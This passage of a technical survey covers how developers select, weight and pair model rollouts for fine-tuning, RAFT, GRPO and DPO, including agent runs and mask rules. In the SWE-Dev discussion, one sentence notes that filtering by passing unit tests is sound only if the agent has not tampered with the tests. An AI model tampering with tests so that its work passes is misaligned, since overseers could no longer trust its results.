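On average, including the failures doubles the size of the first update without changing its direction. The failures can still matter in practice because a batch has only a few rollouts per prompt and developers usually take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, the rollouts no longer come from the current policy, so the two sides of the equation can differ.

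### Training with and without the incorrect rollouts

Xiong and colleagues tested this directly. At each iteration, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts from Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 problems that range from school exercises to olympiad questions. The scores below are average accuracy (%) on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers sampled per problem. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh samples at every iteration. Reinforce is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a reward of +1 or −1.

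| Method | Rollouts used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct only, with weighting and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Repeated DPO | Correct and incorrect pairs | 48.8 | Not reported |
| Reinforce | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | All | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | All, scored relative to their group | 56.3 | 28.4 |
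| Reinforce-Rej | Mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Training on failed samples as well as correct ones did not always produce a better model. Reinforce did worse than plain RAFT on LLaMA, and GRPO beat RAFT++ by 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on LLaMA.

RAFT++ adds two corrections for rollouts that have gone stale. For each token of a correct rollout it maximises

$$\min(s_t,\; 1+\varepsilon), \qquad s_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

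The importance weight s_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, so a token that has become less likely has less influence. The weight is clipped at 1 + ε. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.40 when it was sampled. If an earlier step on the same batch has lowered that to 0.20, the token counts half as much as it did at first. If its probability rises above 0.48, the token stops contributing to the update.

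Weighting without clipping gave lower training rewards than plain RAFT. The weight grows as a token becomes more likely, so without a limit each increase makes the next one larger. Xiong and colleagues suspect that large weights, though rare, destabilise training.

RAFT++ lost its early lead over GRPO because its progress slowed after about 100 iterations. By then, the entropy of its policy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different outputs, had fallen much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a policy trained only on successes stops exploring because its rollouts become too similar to contain new solutions. When they raised the upper clipping limit on LLaMA from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy stayed more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training, even though it still trained only on correct rollouts.

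If all four rollouts for a prompt fail, Reinforce gives each a reward of −1 and lowers the probability of all four. Because the group contains no correct answer to make more likely, the lost probability can go to other wrong answers. Removing these prompts greatly increased Reinforce's training reward on LLaMA, while removing prompts with four correct rollouts increased it only a little. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of prompts and matches GRPO.

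The variant that subtracts the group's mean reward also gives every rollout in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, yet Xiong and colleagues found that it did not improve the training reward. So something besides the all-wrong prompts probably contributes to the gap between Reinforce and GRPO.

All of these runs draw new samples from the policy as they train, so if the policy's outputs become less varied, the next batch of data will be less varied too. A fixed dataset avoids this, but it never gains solutions to problems that the policy learns to solve during training.

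### Imitating incorrect rollouts

GRPO and DPO push the policy away from incorrect rollouts, but other experiments train the model to reproduce them. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on either 22,222 correct reasoning traces from a teacher model or 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics, the incorrect traces produced 94.7% as much improvement as the correct ones.

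One likely reason is that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar result, in which replacing about 10,000 wrong rollouts with correct ones left general reasoning scores about the same. The benefit can also depend on the test. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 38.4% on mathematics after training on incorrect general-knowledge traces and 35.4% after training on correct ones. On general reasoning, the kind of task it had trained on, it scored 52.1% with the incorrect traces and 54.4% with the correct ones. Training on incorrect traces lowered two larger Qwen models' accuracy on general reasoning and did not raise it on mathematics.

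These findings may not apply to a policy that trains on its own rollouts. A student can learn how its teacher lays out and extends a solution even when the answer is wrong, but a policy's own rollouts are already in its style. Researchers are still looking for ways to use the discarded samples. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reuses failed rollouts in rejection-sampling fine-tuning for mathematics, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that plausible wrong answers make better rejected responses for DPO than obviously flawed ones.

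### Why a fixed number of rollouts favours easy problems

Keeping only the correct rollouts also skews the dataset towards easy prompts, because each prompt contributes examples in proportion to its pass rate. The policy is then trained mostly on problems where it has little left to learn.

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, respond by giving each prompt its own number of rollouts. They start from an objective that weights all prompts equally, whatever their pass rates. A hard prompt then has few correct rollouts to estimate its share of the gradient from, so its estimate is noisy. If prompt i has pass rate p_i and gets n_i rollouts, and G_i measures the typical size of the gradient from its correct rollouts, the total variance is at most

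$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\,n_i}$$

For a fixed total number of rollouts, this sum is smallest when n_i is proportional to G_i/√p_i. A prompt with a ninth of the pass rate gets three times as many rollouts if the gradients are equally large. Here is how 16 rollouts would divide between two such prompts:

| | Pass rate 0.9 | Pass rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation: rollouts | 8 | 8 |
| Equal allocation: expected correct | 7.2 | 0.8 |
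| Variance-minimising allocation: rollouts | 4 | 12 |
| Variance-minimising allocation: expected correct | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The easy prompt still has more correct rollouts, but the ratio falls from 9:1 to 3:1, and the variance bound falls by 20%.

Taken literally, the formula would spend almost everything on hopeless prompts, including those whose stored answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which changes the allocation to

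$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}$$

with α above 0 and β at least 2. With α = 0.001 and β = 2, and equal gradients, prompts with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.01 get the same number of rollouts, and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 gets about as few as one with a pass rate of 0.9.

The developer doesn't know p_i or G_i in advance and estimates both from a pilot set of rollouts for each prompt. If the pilot is small, the formula can treat a hard prompt as unsolvable, because a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 66% chance of producing no successes in eight rollouts.

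On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the new allocation raised RAFT++'s average score over five benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6%, and GRPO's from 38.1% to 40.4%. On the 7B model, the final scores hardly changed, with RAFT++ moving from 49.06% to 49.13% and GRPO from 49.1% to 49.9%. Yao and colleagues report that RAFT++ trained the smaller model two to four times faster with the new allocation, but they count only update steps, which leaves out the compute used for the pilot rollouts.

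### A chemistry model trained in three stages

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from its starting materials. The molecules are written in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The checker converts the predicted and recorded products to a standard form and accepts only an exact match. The data comes from US patents and has 40,000 reactions for training and 5,000 for testing.

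1. **Teacher data.** Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, saw each training reaction together with its product and wrote an explanation. The student trained on the explanation followed by the product.
2. **Selected answers.** The student wrote eight rollouts per training reaction, and the researchers fine-tuned it on correct ones. For the 8-billion-parameter student, they kept 47,492 examples from 19,668 reactions.
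3. **Pairs.** The updated student wrote 16 rollouts per reaction. Each reaction with both correct and incorrect rollouts supplied one DPO pair, made up of a random correct rollout and the incorrect one whose product was most similar to the right answer.

The DPO stage used the same β and likelihood weight as Llama 3, 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives test accuracy after each stage.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
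|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| After teacher data | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| After selected answers | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| After pairs | 42.8% | 79.6% |
| Teacher data and pairs, without the selected-answer stage | 37.1% | 78.8% |
| DPO pairs in the full sequence | 28,747 | 12,079 |

Skipping supervised training on selected correct rollouts cut the 8B model's gain after the teacher-data stage by about half. The shorter training sequence still had 26,661 preference pairs, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the smaller gain. The preference loss did not fully replace the supervised stage, even with a likelihood term on the chosen response.

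The evidence that the incorrect rollouts helped is weaker. The pair stage added 3.9 points, but it also used new correct rollouts from a better policy, and Aneesh and colleagues did not compare it with a second round of training on correct answers alone. The gain also depends on the scoring rule. Their main rule accepts an answer that appears inside the model's reasoning, even if the model never marks the reasoning as finished. Under a rule that ignores such answers, the 8B model scored 26.2%, 34.5% and 34.9% after the three stages. The gain from selected answers remains, but the gain from pairs shrinks to 0.4 points, which is within sampling noise.

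For the 27B model, neither later stage made a measurable difference. After the teacher data it had already learned most of the training set:

| Result of eight rollouts per training reaction | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.3% | 65.5% |
| Some correct, some incorrect | 51.5% | 31.7% |
| None correct | 48.2% | 2.8% |

The average pass rate is a poor guide to how many reactions are still useful. For the 27B model, it was 85.8%. If every reaction had that pass rate, the formula for mixed groups would predict that 71% of reactions had both correct and incorrect rollouts. The real figure was less than half that, because the model solved most reactions every time.

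To counter the excess of easy reactions in the 27B model's training data, Aneesh and colleagues kept every correct rollout from the mixed reactions but only one or two from each reaction that the model always solved. They also added the recorded product, without reasoning, for the 1,108 reactions that it never solved. Accuracy still rose by only 0.3 points. Comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of size, because they had different pretraining and the 8B model was trained for 3,000 DPO steps, compared with 378 for the 27B model.

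Even the 8B model mostly became more reliable on reactions it could already solve. In a separate test with nine rollouts per reaction, the later stages raised single-rollout accuracy from 28.7% to 41.6%, but the share of reactions with at least one correct rollout rose only from 63.8% to 67.9%. Voting among nine rollouts from the model trained only on teacher data gave the right answer 46.1% of the time, more often than a single rollout from the final model. The 8B model almost never found the right product for reactions that form a new ring containing elements other than carbon, so selecting from its rollouts could provide almost no correct training examples for those reactions.

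The final 8B model was also more likely to abandon a correct answer when told it was wrong. The researchers replied to every answer that it was wrong, whether or not it was. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this reply lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after training on the teacher data, 4.1 after the selected answers and 9.2 after the pairs. The final model abandoned 32% of its correct answers and fixed only 6% of its incorrect ones.

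Aneesh and colleagues suggest that the model never learned when to revise an answer. Only 11% of the teacher's explanations contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and the checker scores only the final product. That would explain the initial weakness, but not why it doubled after training on pairs.

### A recommendation task where selected answers did not help

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, found no benefit from rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a different task. Their models rank a list of candidate videos using a user's viewing history, with all videos represented by short codes. The user engaged with only one video in each list. The score is 1 if the model ranks that video first, 0.63 if second, falling to 0.39 if fifth, and 0 if lower.

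After supervised training on a teacher's rankings, the researchers drew eight rollouts for each of 6,000 prompts and kept the first valid one that put the right video at the top. Training on these rollouts barely changed the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score, which went from 0.225 to 0.223. The 8B model fell from 0.237 to 0.211, a statistically significant loss on the 400 test users. However, the same 8B checkpoint improved from 0.217 to 0.254 on a separate set of 400 development users, so the test result is weak evidence that the method hurts performance.

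Luck may explain much of the failure. The researchers found an acceptable rollout for about 32% of prompts at both model sizes. Eight random rankings per prompt would have put the right video first at least once for about 24% of prompts. Many of the selected rollouts could therefore be lucky guesses whose reasoning had little to do with why the right video came first. The selection also favoured easy prompts. For the 1.7B model, 62% of lists with 10 candidates produced an example, compared with 13% of lists with 100.

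Tang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, which uses the unsuccessful rollouts too. With a reward of 1 for ranking the right video first and 0 otherwise, the 8B model scored 0.232, no better than before, so including the failures was not enough to improve its ranking. It reached 0.277 when the reward also gave partial credit for ranking the right video second to fifth. Neither reward made a significant difference to the 1.7B model.

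## Tool-using agents trained on their highest-scoring runs

An agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, and reading what they return before its next step. One run, or rollout, can contain dozens of these exchanges, so a single score covers a long chain of actions. Much of the text in a run comes from the tools. Verifiers for agents usually check only the final result, so many runs on the same task tie at full credit, and developers need further rules to choose among them.

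### Which parts of a run the policy learns from

Applied to a whole run, the supervised loss would also train the policy to predict the tool outputs. Developers therefore mask those outputs, as they do the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here m_t is 1 for a token the policy wrote and 0 for a token a tool returned. The tool outputs still stay in the policy's context. If a run has 6,000 tokens and 4,500 come from tools, the loss covers the other 1,500. Without the mask, the policy would train mostly on predicting data it has no way to infer, and it could learn to invent a result instead of calling the tool.

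*ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this mask for supervised fine-tuning of agents that look up worked examples before answering questions about images. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) and *CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) use it in online reinforcement learning. Both also average the loss only over the policy's own tokens, so a long tool output doesn't reduce the weight of the decisions around it.

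The mask keeps every action the policy took, including bad actions in runs that eventually succeeded. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, estimated how common bad actions are in a stronger model's runs on software tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet, used as a judge, marked 4.1% of the steps in test-passing runs as harmful, or about one step in a 25-step run, and 7.1% of the steps in failing runs. The true shares are probably higher, because the judge found only 28% of the harmful steps in a hand-labelled set.

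They then also masked the harmful steps, which stayed in the context but no longer counted towards the loss. The table shows how many tasks a 32-billion-parameter model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests for each fix.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 passing and 5,000 failing runs, all steps | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing runs, all steps | 30.9% |
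| The same passing runs, plus 5,000 failing runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both sets with harmful steps masked | 29.4% |

Masking helped with the failing runs, but extending it to the passing runs lowered the result by 2.8 points. The judge's errors may explain this. About 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful in the hand-labelled set were not, and in a passing run a wrongly flagged step is more likely to be one the solution needed.

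### Selection and tie-breaks in Zephyrus-R1

Zephyrus-R1 trains agents to write weather forecast reports. They first practise on questions with checkable answers, such as which continent had the lowest average humidity at a given pressure level. The agent writes Python code that calls weather tools, and the environment returns the output or an error message. For supervised training, Yu and colleagues sampled eight runs per question from the untrained policy. A run was eligible if it met all of these conditions:

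- The answer received full credit from the verifier. For a numerical question, this means an error of at most 1%.
- The server had recorded at least one call to the tool that the question requires, so a lucky guess without data did not count.
- The final answer was in valid format, and every turn contained either code or an answer.
- No infrastructure failure had occurred.

An error in the agent's own code did not disqualify a run if the agent repaired it.

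Each model produced 5,680 runs, eight for each of 710 questions. The 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, earned full credit and made the required tool call in 1,801 runs, or 31.7%. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 3,125, or 55.0%. On average, each question had 2.5 successful runs from the smaller model and 4.4 from the larger one.

Yu and colleagues kept at most two runs per question, which limits the excess of easy questions described for mathematics. The cap leaves no more than 1,420 runs, less than half of the larger model's successes. To choose the two, they preferred fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. An invented example with five eligible runs shows how the order works:

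| Run | Execution errors | Turns | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 450 | Kept |
| B | 0 | 2 | 700 | Kept |
| C | 0 | 2 | 900 | Dropped for length |
| D | 0 | 4 | 600 | Dropped for turns |
| E | 1 | 3 | 400 | Dropped for its error |

Preferring runs with fewer errors trains the policy to write code that works the first time. It also removes examples of recovering from errors, such as run E. These examples remain only for questions with fewer than two clean runs, which are probably the harder ones.

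Preferring fewer turns teaches the policy to answer early, which saves compute but can remove useful checks. In one run that Yu and colleagues show from a later stage of training, the agent had to find when a Finnish region had its strongest wind. It took five turns, which included looking up the region's registered name and then confirming that its map of the region lined up with the wind data. A run that guessed the name correctly and skipped the check would have won the tie-break with fewer turns.

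The preference for shorter responses trains the model to leave out padding, but also explanations and intermediate reasoning that might help on a harder question. For the 27B model, Yu and colleagues also favoured runs that finished before the turn limit forced an answer.

Their reinforcement-learning reward penalizes turns less strictly. It deducts nothing for the first five turns, then 0.05 for each further turn, up to a total of 0.15. A correct two-turn run and a correct five-turn run get the same reward, while the supervised tie-break always selects the shorter one if neither has errors.

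The table gives average verifier scores on 125 held-out questions, with partial credit for near misses.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.394 | 0.648 |
| Supervised training on selected runs | 0.498 | 0.675 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.572 | 0.687 |
| Selected runs, then reinforcement learning | 0.521 | 0.708 |

Reinforcement learning alone beat training on selected runs at both model sizes, using 2,816 training rollouts compared with the 5,680 sampled for selection. For the 4B model, reinforcement learning did worse when it started from the model trained on selected runs than when it started from the untrained policy. Training on two short, clean runs per question may have made the policy too uniform to explore well afterwards, though Yu and colleagues did not test this. They trained each version once and chose checkpoints on these same 125 questions,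 so the small differences between the trained 27B models may be due to chance.

### Are shorter runs better examples?

Selecting successful runs already favours shorter ones. *SWE-Master* (2026) sampled 3 to 12 runs per software issue and found that the success rate fell as the number of turns rose, with most solved runs taking 20 to 60 turns. Breaking ties in favour of fewer turns strengthens this bias towards short runs.

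In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing among a large teacher model's coding runs, all of which had passed their tests. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on sets of 1,024 runs, changing only the selection rule, and tested each fine-tuned model on SWE-bench Verified.

| Selection rule | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24.4% |
| Lowest structure score | 21.8% |
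| Fewest tokens | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest structure score | 27.6% |
| Highest rating from GPT-4o as judge | 28.4% |

Their structure score comes from the log of each run, without a judge. It rises when an agent narrows its search, does what it has just said it would do, or tries something different after an error, and falls when the agent repeats commands in a loop. The highest-scoring runs averaged fewer steps than random ones (34 against 41) but slightly more tokens. When the researchers chose high-scoring runs with the same lengths as the random set, the model trained on them still solved 27.0%, so length explains little of the gain.

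The researchers trained each version once, and with 500 test tasks, chance can easily move a result by two points, so the difference between the structure score and the GPT-4o rating means little. The 5.8-point gap between training on the runs with the highest structure scores and training on those with the lowest is better evidence that passing runs differ in value as training data. Training on the lowest-scoring runs made the model worse than it was without fine-tuning.

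Not all of the selected habits carried over to the trained model. The highest-scoring training runs averaged 0.83 on a 0-to-1 scale for changing approach after an error. The model trained on them scored 0.19 in its own runs, compared with 0.27 for the model trained on random runs.

Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether runs with fewer turns make better training data. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) replaced raw successful runs with traces built to follow the shortest path to a solution. This raised the share of issues solved from 33.6% to 37.8% for a 4B model and from 56.4% to 59.2% for a 30B model, and both models needed fewer steps. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, instead found that keeping the runs with more turns improved the training data in a broader mix of coding and terminal tasks.

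Task difficulty may account for some of the disagreement. A filter that favours long runs across a whole dataset also favours hard tasks, whereas the tie-break in Zephyrus-R1 compares runs on the same question. In another experiment by Raoof and colleagues, choosing tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long responses gave an average score of 17.4% over three benchmarks, compared with 14.1% for choosing tasks at random.

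### When the selected runs use fewer tools

CacheRL trains a 4B model to use a wide range of tools, using stored tool results instead of live calls. Islam and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the final answers of 1,527 runs on a scale of 0 to 5, and kept the 673 runs that scored at least 3. The runs came from a dataset rather than the policy itself, but the selection works the same way as for sampled rollouts.

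The 673 runs averaged 1.5 tool calls each, compared with 8.1 in the original supervised data. Training on them alone cut the tool-calling rate, the share of rollouts with at least one call, from 83% to 52%. The grades were only part of the cause, because the researchers had already limited the pool to runs with at most five calls. The grader scored the quality of the answer and not how the agent had found it, so it did not correct for this.

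Islam and colleagues then combined the 673 selected runs with the original 3,689, for an average of about 7.1 tool calls per run. They report that training on this mixture restored the variety of tool use and kept the improvement in answers.

The validation reward, which combines GPT-5's grade with rule-based checks such as whether the tool names are valid, rose from 0.432 with the original data to 0.607 with the mixture, though the paper elsewhere reports 0.76 for the same mixture. The reward also changed during the project to penalize answers that discuss the task instead of solving it, so the data may not explain the whole rise. In the step-by-step results, the reward was 0.502 just before the datasets were combined, which would put the gain from mixing at about 0.1.

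Zephyrus-R1 did not have this problem, even though its tie-breaks favour short runs. Runs are eligible only if they call the required tool, and after supervised training the 4B model still made that call in 98.8% of runs, compared with 99.6% before. However, the rule requires only one call and gives no credit for a second call to check the result.

Agents can also stop calling tools because of how successful runs are formatted. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), successful runs by OpenAI's o3-mini often put the reasoning in one turn and the tool call in the next. A student model trained on them learned to write turns with only reasoning and never called a tool. Merging each reasoning turn with the next action solved the problem without changing which runs were in the dataset.

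### How many successful runs to keep

Fine-tuning an agent on a larger number of successful runs generally improves it. In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected coding runs from DeepSeek-V3 and kept those that passed unit tests. This filter is sound only if the agent hasn't tampered with the tests. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 passing runs solved 16.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and one fine-tuned on 2,000 solved 18.0%. In a smaller comparison, repeated three times, fine-tuning on 900 passing runs gave 15.9%, compared with 14.7% for 900 randomly chosen runs.

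Wang and colleagues varied the total number of runs, so their results don't separate the benefit of more runs per task from that of more tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) varied the number of runs per task for agents that solve security puzzles. With the tasks held fixed, a 14B model solved 5.7% of one benchmark after training on one run per task and 9.9% after training on three. A language model wrote these runs without executing any tools, and no unit tests filtered them. The larger dataset also had three times as many examples, so the gain may come partly from more training.

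*Cyber-Zero* attributes the gain to variety, because several runs show different ways to reason about a task and recover from mistakes. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that in mathematics, extra correct solutions helped mainly when they reached the answer in a new way. The two runs that Zephyrus-R1 keeps for each question vary less, because the same tie-breaks choose both.

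## Best-versus-worst pairs drawn from 5 to 400 samples

Sampling more responses per prompt gives developers better ones to choose from for supervised training. In best-versus-worst pairs, it also makes the rejected response worse, because the lowest of 200 scores is usually far below the lowest of five. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that DPO does not benefit from these more extreme pairs beyond a small number of samples.

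The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 after supervised fine-tuning on chat data. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 instructions, at a temperature of 0.8. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a DPO pair.

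The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate uses a regression to remove the judge's bias toward longer answers. The table below shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the last column assuming normally distributed scores.

| Samples per prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Expected gap between best and worst score (standard deviations) |
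|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.75% | – |
| 2 | 31.86% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 45.23% | 2.33 |
| 20 | 46.88% | 3.73 |
| 60 | 42.98% | 4.64 |
| 200 | 43.11% | 5.49 |
| 400 | 42.01% | 5.94 |

Going from two samples to five improved all four models by 0.9 to 13.4 points. Beyond five, the base Llama model's win rate fluctuated without a clear trend, the base Mistral model did no better, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining. Only Llama-3-8B-Instruct was tested at 400 samples.

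### Seven reward positions

To find out whether the chosen or the rejected response caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and the ones closest to μ−2σ, μ−σ, μ, μ+σ and μ+2σ. If a prompt's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, the μ−2σ response is the one that scored closest to 2. The seven can be paired in 21 ways, with the higher-scoring response as the chosen one. Each pairing gives one dataset per model, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each dataset.

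Pairing μ+2σ with μ−2σ gave the best result in most cases. With this pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with the usual best-versus-worst pair from five samples. Pairing μ+2σ with μ+σ gave only 34.63%. A reward model makes many mistakes when two scores are close, so the rejected response was probably the better one in some of those pairs.

The same model's results with 400 samples show how much depends on the rejected response:

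| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: μ+2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| μ−2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ−σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ+σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ+2σ | 28.42% | – |

When the highest-scoring response was the chosen one, any rejected response from μ−2σ up to μ worked about equally well, although Xiao and colleagues call μ−2σ the key to good results. Results were clearly worse at both ends of the score range. Rejected responses near the top were too similar in quality to the chosen one, and using the lowest-scoring response gave results about 7 points lower than using one at μ−2σ. If scores are normally distributed, about nine of 400 fall below μ−2σ, so replacing the worst response with roughly the ninth worst was enough to recover those points.

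An extra experiment with 200 samples gives a rough idea of the noise. The researchers added positions at μ−3σ and μ−4σ, but the lowest of 200 normal draws is only about 2.75σ below the mean, so the response closest to μ−4σ is usually the lowest one. These nearly identical datasets gave 43.11%, 43.61% and 44.10%. A one-point difference therefore means little, but the 5-point gap to μ−2σ, at 48.12%, is harder to attribute to chance.

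### Does the policy overfit?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that extreme pairs lead the policy to overfit. Among six datasets that shared the same chosen response, the one with the lowest-scoring rejected response reached the lowest training loss, but its policy did worse than those trained on intermediate rejected responses. Raising n from 5 to 400 for best-versus-worst pairs also lowered the loss without improving the win rate. With the highest-scoring rejected response (μ+2σ), the loss stopped falling early, which they interpreted as underfitting.

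The score gap between the best and worst samples keeps growing with n. In their theoretical account, the logarithm in the DPO loss levels off as this gap widens, so each pair provides less to learn from and the policy fits statistical outliers.

One weakness in the argument is that the DPO loss does not include the reward model's scores, so a large score gap can matter only indirectly, if it makes the two texts easier for the policy to tell apart. The 400-sample results are also evidence against the gap itself being the cause. Pairing the highest-scoring response with one at μ−2σ gave 49.09%, while pairing one at μ+2σ with the lowest-scoring response gave 39.35%, even though both pairs have an expected gap of about 5σ.

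A low training loss is also not clear evidence of overfitting here. Xiao and colleagues trained for a single epoch, so the loss on each new batch measured how well the policy separated pairs it had not yet trained on. The low loss suggests that the policy learned a distinction that carried over to new pairs but did little to improve its ordinary answers.

One likely reason is that the policy rarely writes such bad responses. The worst of five samples comes from the bottom 5% of the policy's responses only 23% of the time, while the worst of 200 almost always does. Pairs built from 200 samples therefore mainly train the policy to avoid failures it seldom produces, and provide little signal about how a good answer differs from an average one.

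### The best of n against the worst of five

Xiao and colleagues derived a rule from these results. The chosen response is the best of all n samples, and the rejected one is the worst of five picked at random. As n grows, the chosen response improves while the rejected one stays about as bad.

The worst of five samples is described as a stand-in for μ−2σ, but if scores are normally distributed, its expected position is about μ−1.16σ, and it falls below μ−2σ only 11% of the time. The rule of using the worst of five as the rejected response doesn't depend on this match, since rejected responses at μ−σ did almost as well as those at μ−2σ. The rule keeps extremely low scores out of most pairs.

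With this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct slipped slightly between 100 and 200. With Skywork, a different reward model, results rose, then levelled off. The extra samples made little difference on standard benchmarks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 76.9% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems after training with five samples and 77.3% with 200.

For 400 samples, Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% under the label of their own method, compared with 42.0% for best-versus-worst pairs. Both of the AlpacaEval figures for their method match the run that used μ−2σ as the rejected response, so this result does not appear to test the worst-of-five rule. The comparison also uses a weak baseline:

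| Training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Samples | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst, earlier published result | 5 | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Best-versus-worst, run by Xiao and colleagues | 5 | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| Best-versus-worst, run by Xiao and colleagues | 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Reported as their method | 400 | 49.1% | 50.2% |

The published baseline comes from the paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Drawing 80 times as many samples raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.9 points over that baseline and by 3.9 points over the researchers' own five-sample run. There is good evidence that a developer with hundreds of samples should not use the very worst one as the rejected response, but the case for drawing hundreds of samples is much weaker.

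### Improving the chosen or the rejected response

The rule assumes that improving the chosen response helps more than worsening the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by varying the quality of one response at a time. They collected existing responses to UltraFeedback prompts from several sources, used a reward model to sort five per prompt into quality tiers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of tiers. Each figure below is a length-controlled win rate averaged over three training runs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

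| Tier of the response that varies | As rejected response, with the best one chosen | As chosen response, with the worst one rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, and changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. The worst of five responses worked best as the rejected one here. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' result, since best-versus-worst pairs also worked well in their experiments when drawn from only five samples.

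In another experiment, Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the reward gap from that of the chosen response's quality. Keeping the chosen responses but replacing the rejected ones widened the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points in one dataset and from 1.34 to 4.51 in another, but raised the win rate by only 1.4 and 0.8 points. When they instead used better chosen responses and kept the gap about the same, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Much of the benefit of selecting pairs with a large gap may therefore come from the better chosen responses that those pairs usually have.

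The researchers explain the asymmetry with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, that policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The rejected responses affect the policy only through the ratio. Two quite different sets of rejected responses can lead to similar policies, because with either set the ratio is close to zero for the kinds of text that almost never appear among the chosen responses. The rejected responses still matter, because if they have the same distribution as the chosen ones, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy learns nothing.

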